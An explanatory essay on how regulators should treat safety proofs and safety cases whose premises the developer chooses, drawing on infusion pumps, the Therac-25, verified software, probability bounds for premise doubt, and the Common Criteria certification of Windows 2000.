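# Regulating safety proofs whose key premises are chosen by the developer

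## What a safety proof assumes and who chooses the assumptions

Before an aircraft, a nuclear plant or a medical pump goes into service, its developer usually has to persuade someone else that it is safe. One way is with a safety proof, a mathematical or structured argument that a system is safe provided certain premises hold. A premise, which engineers more often call an assumption, is a statement that the proof takes as given. Premises describe the system's users, its hardware, the conditions around it and what counts as harm, and in most industries the developer writes them. Regulators have dealt with such proofs for decades. Researchers now propose them for advanced AI, which raises the question of how far a regulator should trust a proof whose key premises came from the company that wants approval.

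### A pump and its dose limit

A patient-controlled analgesia pump feeds painkiller into the bloodstream and lets the patient request an extra dose by pressing a button. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus and Answer Set Programming* (2024) examines the requirements of one open pump design, which are essentially to relieve pain without ever giving a harmful amount. Suppose a developer wants to prove one part of this, that the pump never gives more than 0.05 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in any hour.

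The software keeps a running total of the drug delivered over the past hour. When the patient presses the button, the software releases a dose only if the total including that dose stays within the limit. The proof is that the total starts at zero, waiting can only lower it as old doses drop out of the hour, and the software releases no dose that would push it over the limit. So the total never exceeds the limit.

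The proof covers only two numbers in the pump's memory. The patient's safety depends on three more assumptions. The limit of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram per hour must be right for this drug and this patient, the flow sensor must be accurate, and the nurse must have entered the right weight. A child of 20 kilograms should get at most 1 milligram an hour. If the nurse enters the weight in pounds, as 44, the pump will allow 2.2 milligrams an hour, even though the proof is still correct.

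All of this is plausible. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2014 guidance on infusion pumps lists causes of hazards, including sensors that fail or drift out of calibration, users who enter the wrong drug concentration, and users who bypass the software's dose limits because the limits do not suit the treatment.

### Valid reasoning and false premises

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The pump proof is valid, but it is unsound when the weight is in pounds. A computer can check the proof's validity line by line, but not whether the nurse read the scales properly.

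*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with a design flaw that gave overdoses to patients, several of whom died. The paper models the machine as C, the nurse's normal sequence of keystrokes as E (the environment), and the safety property as P, which requires a component called the flattener to be in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. Verification checks whether the machine and the environment running together always satisfy P (E‖C ⊨ P). The Therac-25 passes under E, in which the nurse picks a beam, presses enter, waits for "beam ready" and fires. But if the nurse picks the electron beam, goes back with the up arrow and switches to X-ray, a sequence outside E, the machine can fire before the flattener has rotated into position. The example shows that a machine can be lethal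 even when its verification is correct, although the manufacturer never relied on this proof, which the researchers built long after the accidents.

Their model of a pain pump has the same weakness. The pump is supposed to give no medicine after a power failure, and the proof of this succeeds because the assumed workflow has the nurse plug the pump in, run the treatment and only then unplug it. The pump tolerates four departures from this workflow, most of them changes of settings before treatment, but none in which someone unplugs it unexpectedly.

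Bugs in verified software have mostly come from outside the part that developers proved. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) traces CompCert's bugs to its specification and to components that its developers trusted without proof. In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described 105 million automated test runs on a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct. The runs found no memory errors in the proved code, but they found one in the underlying runtime system, which every proof of this type assumes to be correct, and a crash in a file parser that nobody had verified. However, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, of which nine were in unverified code and four were in the specifications and proofs themselves.

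### Formal proofs, safety cases and conditional guarantees

A formal proof is a safety proof with mathematical steps that a computer can check. The pump argument would be one if the developer wrote it out this way. Some of a formal proof's premises can be written into the theorem itself. For instance, the main theorem about the compression library is that if an input is smaller than one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original.

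Most systems are too messy for a theorem about the whole system, so developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the safety case holds, which includes its assumptions. Unlike a formal proof, a safety case can start from true premises and still reach a false conclusion, because test results and expert opinion can make a claim likely without guaranteeing it.

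Developers often draw safety cases as diagrams in the Goal Structuring Notation, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, maintains. The SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) uses rectangles for claims, circles for pointers to evidence, and context boxes for the terms and scope of a claim. An oval marked A holds an assumption, defined as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", which applies to the entire argument beneath the point where it is attached. One example in the standard argues for safety by showing that all hazards have been eliminated. Much of that argument depends on the assumption attached to this step: "All credible hazards have been identified".

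Some premises appear in a safety case as context, outside the ovals that mark assumptions. SCSC sketches a safety case for an imaginary insulin pump, with the top claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The sketch attaches several items to this claim as context: the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use", a list of credible hazards, and details of the patients and places of use. A developer who shortened the hazard list or weakened the definition of "adequately safe" would have an easier case to make without adding an assumption to the diagram.

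When a safety proof concludes with a number, it guarantees that the chance of harm is at most that number if the premises hold. In symbols, P(harm | A) ≤ ε, where A is all the premises together and ε is the upper limit. Suppose the pump can overdose a patient only when the flow sensor fails, and the developer puts the failure rate at no more than once in 100,000 hours. The chance of an overdose during a ten-hour infusion is then at most 10/100,000, or 1 in 10,000. That figure does not cover an infusion in which the nurse entered the patient's weight in pounds, so the patient's actual risk also depends on how likely the premises are to be false.

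### Five kinds of premise

Rushby, in *Logic and Epistemology*, lists questions that formal verification leaves open: whether the specification is right, whether the analysed program corresponds to what the real system does, with its compiler, libraries and hardware, and whether the assumptions and models describe the environment correctly. The last question covers three kinds of premise that a regulator would check in quite different ways: a model of behaviour, a number and a list of permitted uses. Together with the first two questions, that gives five kinds of premise.

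The specification states precisely what counts as safe behaviour. For the Therac-25, it requires the flattener to be in place during X-ray treatment but does not forbid it during electron treatment, when using it could leave the patient with too small a dose. Meira-Góes and colleagues point out that a designer might want a stronger property for that reason. A proof of the weaker property is valid even if the patient is undertreated in this way.

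A world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings and how they respond. The description of the nurse's keystrokes in E is a small example. *Igloo* (2020), which presents a method for verifying distributed systems, states the premise that the modelled environment must include every possible behaviour of the real one, including that of attackers. Developers can assume less by verifying the operating system too, but no formal proof can remove the assumption about what an attacker can do.

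Numerical bounds and rates are the easiest premises to spot. A bound is a limit that the proof assumes a quantity never exceeds, such as the one gigabyte in the compression theorem or the hardest braking expected from the vehicle ahead of an automated car. The pump sensor's failure rate is an example of an assumed rate.

Operating conditions are the circumstances in which the developer says people will use the system, and for which it offers the proof. If a pump's safety proof assumes a trained nurse on a ward, it does not apply in a living room, where the FDA expects children and pets to tamper with the parts. The conditions can also include other machines. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests recording, for example as an assumption, that System A is safe when System B is in a certain configuration.

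The remaining premise is that the analysed model matches the built system. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost layer of an operating system, with a formal proof that extends down to its C code. Its developers list the proof's premises in *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors are correct and that the hardware works as specified, and they leave about 1,200 lines of start-up code outside the proof. They acknowledge that one premise is false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model captures every channel through which information can escape, but the model omits timing. The developers restrict the conclusion to the channels in the model.

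The kinds of assumption are not sharply separated. "Nobody unplugs the pump during treatment" is part of the world model if it appears in a diagram of the nurse's actions, but an operating condition if it appears in the manual. Putting it in the manual makes the nurse, rather than the manufacturer, responsible for keeping it true.

### Who writes the premises

Certification involves three roles. The developer builds the system and writes the safety proof. An assessor independent of the developer examines the proof and its premises. The regulator decides whether the system may go into service. One body can hold two of these roles. Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator sometimes both reviews and decides, and the FDA does both for pumps. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose much the same division for AI, with government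 bodies or accredited third parties checking what developers submit.

The developer usually chooses the premises because it knows the design and has the test data. FDA describes safety cases as specific to each device and dependent on "manufacturer-specified design requirements". For AI, Buhl and colleagues argue that regulators tend to have less information, fewer resources and less expertise than the companies they oversee, so putting the burden on the developer is efficient. But the developer's knowledge is also incomplete. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) notes that engineers rarely document such assumptions fully and often don't know every component in enough detail to write good ones.

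The same work gives a legitimate reason for keeping premises narrow. Verifying a component for a broader environment than it will meet may produce overly pessimistic results and spurious failures. For example, no pump could be proved safe if the proof had to cover anything a nurse might do.

Meira-Góes and colleagues note that if a system is safe in an environment, deleting behaviours from that environment cannot make it unsafe. Formally, if E′ allows only behaviours that E also allows, and E‖C ⊨ P, then E′‖C ⊨ P. A developer whose proof fails can therefore either change the machine or remove the offending behaviour from E. The Therac-20, the predecessor of the Therac-25, had hardware interlocks that blocked the X-ray beam until the flattener was in place. The Therac-25 omitted them because they were expensive. An interlock costs money on every unit sold, whereas assuming that nurses never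 press the up arrow costs nothing. The developer has a conflict of interest in choosing between them because it profits from approval.

If a developer narrows the premises so far that they contradict one another, no situation satisfies them all, and any conclusion follows. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined a verified code library from Amazon's cloud division and found specification bugs, partly by searching for conclusions that the analysis could never reach. Those bugs look like accidents, but a conflict of interest can do damage even without bad faith, because a developer with a deadline will probably search harder for a premise that makes a proof succeed than for one that makes it fail.

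Outsiders can also struggle to tell what a developer has assumed. Kobeissi blames much of the false confidence in the cryptographic libraries on an unclear boundary between the code with proofs and the code that users must simply trust. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replies on behalf of the company behind both libraries that its staff have always explained what they verify and which trust assumptions they make. He also says the company has begun revising its documentation to make this clearer.

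### Four possible choosers

By default, the developer chooses the premises, but a standards body could fix a premise for a whole industry, which would stop competitors from choosing whichever number is most convenient. Industry still has a say in that choice, since BAE Systems and Thales were among the contributors to SCSC's standard, alongside the UK Ministry of Defence and the University of York.

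A regulator could set the premises itself. They would apply to everyone and outsiders could read them, but Buhl and colleagues warn that rules go out of date quickly and that rule-making attracts lobbying. An independent assessor could also bring its own premises to a proof that someone else wrote. The method of Meira-Góes and colleagues would suit this because it computes the largest sets of departures from E that a system can survive. An assessor could ask for those sets instead of accepting E as it stands. An assessor paid by the developer would have a milder form of the developer's conflict of interest.

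Different parties can also choose different premises within one proof. In the pump guidance, FDA names four system hazards that every safety case should address, from delivery errors to traumatic injury. The manufacturer identifies what could cause them in its device and justifies its criteria for an acceptable safety control. FDA's reviewers use data from pumps already on the market to test whether the arguments hold.

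## How a doubtful premise weakens a proof

A regulator deciding whether hospitals may use a pump needs the overall chance of harm, including cases where a premise of the safety proof is false. A conditional guarantee leaves those cases out, but a two-line probability calculation can include them. When the proven risk is very small, the overall chance of harm usually depends far more on doubt about the premises than on the number the developer proved.

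### The basic inequality

Let A again stand for all the premises together. Harm can happen with A true or with A false, so

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A).

The proof puts P(harm | A) at no more than ε, and P(A) cannot exceed 1, so the first product is at most ε. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(not A) × P(harm | not A).

Suppose a developer proves that ε is 10⁻⁹, and there is a one in a thousand chance that a premise is false. If harm is certain whenever a premise fails, the bound is 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³, or about one in a thousand, which is a million times the proven figure. If a false premise leads to harm only 1% of the time, the bound is 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 100,000, which is still ten thousand times the proven figure. Strengthening the proof to cut ε to 10⁻¹² lowers this second bound by only about one part in ten thousand.

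Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this argument about scientific estimates of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. In their version, A means that the whole argument is sound, including its calculations. They note that a flaw in an argument about a middling risk could just as well mean that the risk is lower than estimated, but if the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Even a proof that harm is impossible only sets ε to zero and leaves the second term in place. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and concludes that the upper limit on its risk is mostly the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

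### One premise, a whole fleet

Sensors fail at different times in different pumps, but a premise about the design or the drug is usually true or false for every pump at once. Suppose hospitals run a million infusions a year on one pump model. If random sensor failures cause an overdose in 1 in 10,000 infusions, the number of overdoses will stay fairly close to 100 a year.

Now suppose the sensors never fail, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the dose limit is wrong for the drug, in which case 1% of infusions do harm. The expected number of injuries is ten a year, but the actual number will be zero if the limit is right and about 10,000 if it is wrong. More hours of use do not bring the yearly number closer to ten.

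Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) warn in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that an assessor who has a cautious bound for a single use cannot just multiply it over a system's lifetime. The beliefs that are most pessimistic about one use may not be the most pessimistic about many uses.

### Twenty premises at 99%

If a proof needs twenty premises, each 99% likely to be true and independent of the others, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The chance that at least one is false is then about 18%. Without independence, the chance that all of them hold could be as low as 80%, when no two are ever false together and the 1% chances of error add up to 20%, or as high as 99%, when they are all false together or not at all.

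In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a seven-component fragment of a safety case arguing that an advanced AI model is not capable enough to make cyberattacks worse. They found that 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. They expect that to be very hard to reach, especially for judgments about future events.

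One claim in the safety case is that a dangerous AI function would be out of service within a week. This requires the developer to detect a new kind of attack within a day, update the safety case within five days, and take the system offline within another day. Confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to 22%.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, agree with that calculation because each step depends on the ones before it. But they no longer recommend multiplication as a general rule, because some parts of a safety case support the same claim in different ways, and multiplying would lower confidence in the claim when it should rise. This exception doesn't apply to the premises of a formal proof, since the theorem applies only when all of them hold.

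### What testing can buy

Developers can reduce the doubt about some premises by testing them. For example, an observer could watch n treatments to check the premise that nobody unplugs a pump during treatment. If the true rate of unplugging is p per treatment and the treatments are independent, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At any higher rate, the observer would see a violation more than 95% of the time, so seeing none gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 treatments without a violation, and supporting a limit of one in a billion would take about three billion.

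The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Three thousand treatments on hospital wards are weak evidence about pumps in living rooms, and if the same ten nurses gave all of them, the treatments are not really independent. Bishop and colleagues use a stricter 99% confidence level, which requires 4,602 tests without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. They add that the test cases must occur as often as they would in real use, and that the test oracle, whatever decides if a test passed, must never miss a failure. Testing a premise therefore depends on new premises, although these may be easier to check.

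The reliability that evidence can support may be modest, as the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain shows. Bishop and colleagues report that the software in its main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the wider plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the plant had a simpler hardware backup that could justify a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and representative testing supported it after the reactor was licensed.

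### Choosing among honest estimates

A developer can make a premise more favourable without lying. Suppose five methods of estimating a risk are equally defensible, and their results follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the estimates form a bell curve. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, use this distribution for judgments of failure rates and note that reactor safety studies often do too. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation σ of 1, about two-thirds of estimates fall between 0.37 and 2.7 times the central value.

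The lowest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the center, and e^(−1.16) is about 0.31. A developer who reports the most favourable of the five estimates will therefore typically report about a third of the central value, or about a sixth with twenty methods to choose from. With five estimates, the reported figure will exceed the central value only one time in 32. If the proof multiplies three rates, each the lowest of five, the product will be about a thirtieth of what the central values would give.

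An outsider who sees only the reported figure can't detect any of this, though researchers have found ways to measure bias in firms' own models.

Reporting the most likely value instead of the average also makes a risk look smaller, because a log-normal distribution has a long tail of high values. When σ is 1, the average is about 4.5 times the most likely value, and Bloomfield and colleagues put the ratio at roughly ten when σ is 1.2. They also asked twelve experts to judge a safety function in a real case study. Three had serious doubts about it, and the other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands. But the average failure probability implied by the nine experts' judgments was 1 in 100.

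### Assumption doubt and two-legged arguments

Researchers who study safety-critical software call uncertainty about premises "assumption doubt". Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider a claim that test results support with 99% confidence if the tests represent real use. If an assessor is only 99% sure that they do, the doubt about the claim can double, from 1% to about 2%. More tests can reduce the original 1%, but not the 1% added by doubt about whether the tests represent real use.

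A common remedy is to add a second argument for the same claim, making a two-legged argument. One British defence standard suggested basing one leg on logical proof and the other on statistical testing. Suppose that each leg would give 90% confidence if its assumption were true, and that each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. One leg alone gives 81% confidence. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's calculation, two legs give 89.1% if the assumptions are independent, so that the chance of both being false is 1%. If that chance is 5%, they give 85.5%. If both legs rest on the same assumption, confidence stays at 81%.

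Doubts about different premises are rarely independent. Someone who discovers that the tests did not represent real use has reason to suspect that the people who designed them also misunderstood the requirements when they wrote the specification.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety argument with two legs, a proof that relies on the specification and testing that relies on the oracle. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12, and together they left 0.045. In another, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong, and the system passed both the proof and 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt was 0.00022 if the oracle was always right when the specification was wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle was always wrong in those cases.

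A successful second leg of a safety argument can even reduce confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, clean tests alone gave 99.96% confidence, and adding a successful proof lowered this to 96.7%. This happens because in their model a program always passes verification against a wrong specification but often fails against a correct one, so a pass is some evidence that the specification is wrong. They concede that some of the beliefs behind this example look unrealistic. A more ordinary problem is that both legs may share a premise. If a developer backs up a proof with simulations that use the same world model, the simulations give little protection against that model being wrong.

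### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, is a method for building safety cases that requires developers to look for doubts and write them down. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), its cases contain side claims and defeaters as well as the usual claims, evidence and arguments. Side claims hold extra justification or assumptions for a step, and defeaters are recorded reasons for doubting a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) says that a finished case also includes the answered defeaters, so a reader can see which objections the developer considered.

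*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. For example, a hospital record of a weight entered in pounds would rebut the claim that nurses enter patients' weights correctly. Evidence that the supporting study had observed only nurses who knew that someone was watching would undercut the claim.

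Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. In later work, they check the logic and deal with defeaters (specific doubts about the argument) before assigning any probabilities. Developers must resolve each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Small doubts can add up, so ten warnings that an automated code checker could not settle might be acceptable, but a hundred would not be.

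Like the Goal Structuring Notation, Assurance 2.0 allows assumptions without evidence, but experts estimate how likely each one is to be true. These estimates can show which premises need their own arguments. In one example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a case for correct software simply assumes that the test oracle is right. Their analysis showed that incorrect software would pass its tests 33% of the time, partly because the oracle was poor. Requiring high confidence, before testing began, that the specification was testable cut this to 13%. They made up the input probabilities, so the example illustrates the method and doesn't measure any real process.

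How well the method works depends on who looks for the defeaters, and even a well-meaning developer has blind spots. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the safety case.

### Can anyone estimate the doubt?

One objection is that nobody knows P(not A) for a new kind of system, because there is no record of failures in similar systems. An invented probability could give false comfort. NASA's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

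Some of the techniques also gave absurd answers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one in which confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence that the hazard list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%. They reply that their own method would reject a premise with 0.01% confidence before calculating anything. That answers the counterexample but does not show that experts can estimate the probabilities well.

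Regulators have to decide even when the probabilities are uncertain. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the Challenger disaster, argues that there is no alternative to using rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Ord and colleagues add that crude estimates are often enough. They cite an analysis which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals do. Studies of hospital drug charts imply dosing errors in about 1–2% of administrations. These figures do not measure P(not A) for a pump or an AI system, but they make it hard to believe a claim that P(not A) is one in a million without exceptional evidence.

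The inequality can also be turned around to give a threshold. If a regulator will accept a total risk of at most T, then it is enough that

P(not A) ≤ (T − ε) / P(harm | not A).

With T at one in a million, ε at one in a billion and a 1% chance of harm when a premise fails, P(not A) must be no more than about 1 in 10,000. The regulator needs to know only whether the developer can defend a figure below that limit, not the exact probability. Such thresholds can be demanding. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert who has only prior beliefs must be 99.91% confident that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 to treat that probability as no worse than 1 in 1,000. Their calculation assigns the remaining 0.09% to the worst case, in which the system fails every time.

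Assessors can also use a range for P(not A), such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the chance of harm when the premise fails is 1%, the risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, so the developer misses a target of one in a million anywhere in the range. A safeguard that works even when the premise is false, like the Therac-20's hardware interlocks, could lower that 1% to 1 in 100,000. The bound would then be about 1 in 10 million at the pessimistic end of the range, and the developer would meet the target without the assessors having to agree on how likely the premise was to be true.

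## Software certification: threats, boundaries and models of the machine

Under the Common Criteria, the main international standard for certifying the security of software and hardware, the developer writes down its premises, a laboratory checks the product against them, and customers judge whether the premises fit their own offices. Nobody has to estimate how likely a premise is to be false. Most of these evaluations are structured arguments, without formal proof, that a product resists certain attacks in certain surroundings, so a false premise can undermine them just as it undermines a safety case.

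### From Security Target to certificate

The vendor starts by writing a Security Target. According to *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (Graydon and Kelly, 2013), it contains a description of the product, the security problem, the objectives for the product and for its surroundings, and detailed requirements. The security problem consists of threats, assumptions and the customer's policies. The description sets the product's boundary, meaning the components, versions and settings the certificate will cover. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), by atsec, a company that runs testing laboratories, calls the Security Target the basis for agreement between developer and evaluator on what the evaluation covers.

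Either the product or its surroundings must deal with each threat. Suppose a thief could pull the disk out of a file server. The vendor can encrypt the disk or assume that the server stands in a locked room. The laboratory can test the encryption, but the assumption becomes an instruction to the customer to keep the server in a locked room.

The laboratory first checks that the Security Target is sound and consistent, then checks the product against it. The *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from a government program called the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), describes how this worked in the United States. The vendor hired and paid a commercial laboratory, and validators acting for NIAP monitored the laboratory's work. If the product passed, NIAP added it to a public list.

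Nobody in this process has to check that the assumptions are realistic. Part 1 of the standard calls the security problem "axiomatic", so the evaluation does not cover how the vendor arrived at it. A vendor working without a template can therefore exclude a threat by assumption as long as it states the assumption, much as vendors of privacy software can choose the parameter that limits how much their statistics reveal.

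The certificate also carries an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7, which measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A higher level gives more confidence that the product meets its requirements, but the requirements may be weak. Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-systems researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gave the example of a customer who needs software that paints the screen black and a vendor whose software very reliably paints it red. The vendor's software could earn EAL4 and still be useless to that customer.

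A protection profile is a template for the Security Targets of a class of products, such as firewalls or operating systems. Governments, industry groups or customers can write one, and its threats and assumptions apply to every vendor that claims to conform.

### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate. Microsoft paid for the evaluation, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) carried it out, and the Aerospace Corporation validated it for NIAP. The template was the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the agency derived from a 1985 Defense Department standard. The profile required only EAL3, a lower level.

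The profile offers protection suited to an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that faces inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It does not cover determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. It lists no specific threats and bases its objectives on three policies: only authorized people may use the system, they may see only what they need to know, and they are accountable for what they do.

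Microsoft added its own threats in the Security Target. It also added an assumption about hardware, which appears in Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security* but not in the NSA's profile. The main premises appear below, each with an invented case that would make it false.

| Premise | Who wrote it | A case in which it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators are competent and never careless or hostile | NSA | An administrator about to be fired copies the payroll |
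| Authorized users cooperate in a benign environment | NSA | A clerk tries to guess a manager's password |
| Every connected system has the same management and security policy | NSA | The office connects to the internet |
| Computers stand in facilities with controlled access | NSA | An employee takes a laptop home |
| The hardware lets only the evaluated security software start | Microsoft | Someone starts the machine from a floppy disk |

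The official documents differ on one of these premises, whether users can be trusted. NIAP's validation report describes the environment as relatively benign but says that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to bypass the controls. The profile, however, assumes that authorized users will cooperate. A customer who read only one document could misunderstand what SAIC had checked.

The Register's *How to get certified security for Win2k, by Microsoft* (2002) pointed out that, under the premise about connected systems, anything that communicates with the certified machines has to be, in effect, part of the certified system. Adding a computer with a different operating system would therefore take the network outside the certificate. The premise was false for any machine on the open internet, where the Code Red worm had infected hundreds of thousands of computers through Microsoft's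 web server software in July 2001.

The boundary of the Windows 2000 evaluation was also narrow. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reported that it left out e-mail services, web-based applications, the firewall functions and Terminal Services, which let people work on a server remotely. The certificate applied only to listed hardware, with a particular service pack, one extra patch and the prescribed settings. The article concluded that Windows 2000 was "securable" rather than secure.

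### Shapiro's criticism and the replies

Shapiro (2002), in *Understanding the Windows 2000 EAL4 Evaluation*, restated the profile as advice to customers not to connect the system to the internet, run e-mail on it, or install software from anyone they couldn't trust completely. In his view, Microsoft had spent millions of dollars documenting that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. He conceded that no standardized operating-system profile at the time was more complete, and that commercial Unix-type systems were no better, though they were harder to break into.

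Shapiro also claimed that EAL4 does not require evaluators to examine the software and that they inspect essentially none of the code. Microsoft (2002), however, had told the public that SAIC's laboratory conducts "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level". Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, quotes the evaluation manual, which supports neither claim. At EAL4, evaluators examine a sample of the code, choose its size themselves, and keep sampling if they find cause for concern. They also run independent tests and search for weaknesses that an attacker of low ability could exploit.

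The dispute about code matters less than the dispute about premises. Even an exhaustive code review would have shown only that Windows 2000 was secure among cooperative users on a closed network. Jarvis agreed with Shapiro that the profile's requirements could not protect an internet-connected system, but replied that nobody had claimed they could.

The main defence of Microsoft is that its customers had asked for this profile. Ray Potter, who had run a certification program at another vendor, argued this in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification* (2005), a post about later Windows versions. He wrote that many government customers required the profile, so critics should not blame Microsoft for pursuing it, even if the procurement policy was not the best solution. Jarvis traces the pressure to a US policy of January 2000 that required Common Criteria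 evaluations for products handling national security information. Luman (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, noted that most competing commercial Unix vendors with certificates under the older standard were also seeking EAL4 against this profile.

This defence is persuasive about blame, because the NSA wrote most of the premises and had no stake in Windows sales, and Microsoft printed them in its own guide for administrators. But coming from a government did not make the premises any truer, and the profile had gone out of date, as regulators' rules often do. In a mailing-list post, also titled *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002), Shapiro argued that customers should read the profile's "moderate" level of risk as low, because the term dated from a time when few machines were routinely connected to the internet.

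Few customers seem to have met the premises, either. Potter thought it very likely that they were not running Windows in the evaluated configuration. The announcement led with the certificate, but anyone who wanted to check the premises would have had to work through a 121-page Security Target.

Letting vendors choose their laboratory created another problem. In Route Fifty's *Under attack*, Shapiro said that vendors who could not get what they wanted from one evaluator were going to another. Participating countries accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4, and customers couldn't repeat an evaluation because the code and most of the evidence were secret. Of the 186 validated products the article reported, 176 were at EAL2, 3 or 4 and only two were at EAL7, the level that requires formal proof. NIAP's director answered that the program was working with vendors on their complaints and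 exploring alternatives.

### Shared profiles and exact conformance

The United States later stopped letting vendors choose an assurance level and write their own Security Target from scratch. It now requires conformance to an approved profile, usually exact conformance, which means the vendor must adopt the profile's threats, assumptions and requirements as written and may add or drop something only where the profile offers an option. Under exact conformance, Microsoft could not have added its own assumption about hardware, or claimed extra protections unless the profile provided for them.

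Other countries have moved in the same direction through collaborative protection profiles, which international technical communities write. Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* lists the profiles whose evaluations all members of the recognition agreement accept. Since 2014, the agreement has covered other new certificates only up to EAL2. The supporting documents also tell laboratories which checks to perform, so a vendor gains less by seeking a lenient laboratory.

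Developers still have a say in the premises, but so do others. The community for network devices such as routers credits its November 2025 profile to representatives of industry, government agencies, testing laboratories and universities (ND iTC, 2025). A vendor in such a group can argue for a convenient assumption, but its competitors will get the same benefit, and the government members can object.

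The assumption of a trusted administrator is still common. Common Criteria's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022* (2025) reproduces a note from the current edition that profiles typically assume administrators follow the product's security policies at all times, though not every profile trusts them equally. Some version of this assumption is hard to avoid because administrators must be able to change settings, but it leaves out both the malicious insider and the outsider who has stolen an administrator's password.

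The move to the current edition, CC:2022, has been slow. The Common Criteria transition policy allowed evaluations claiming exact conformance to start under the old edition until the end of 2025, but atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2023) gives the deadline as the end of 2026. In March 2026, the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) reported significant challenges in converting the profiles and listed new international work on extending the standard to evaluating AI functions.

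The European Union's certification scheme, EUCC, builds on the Common Criteria and has applied since February 2025. A regulation that year amended the scheme to add transition rules. One of the added documents lets certifications that depend on particular profiles keep using formal models of a product's security policy until those profiles are updated by their authors. A change in the standard can therefore put the acceptance of a formal proof in doubt even when the proof contains no error.

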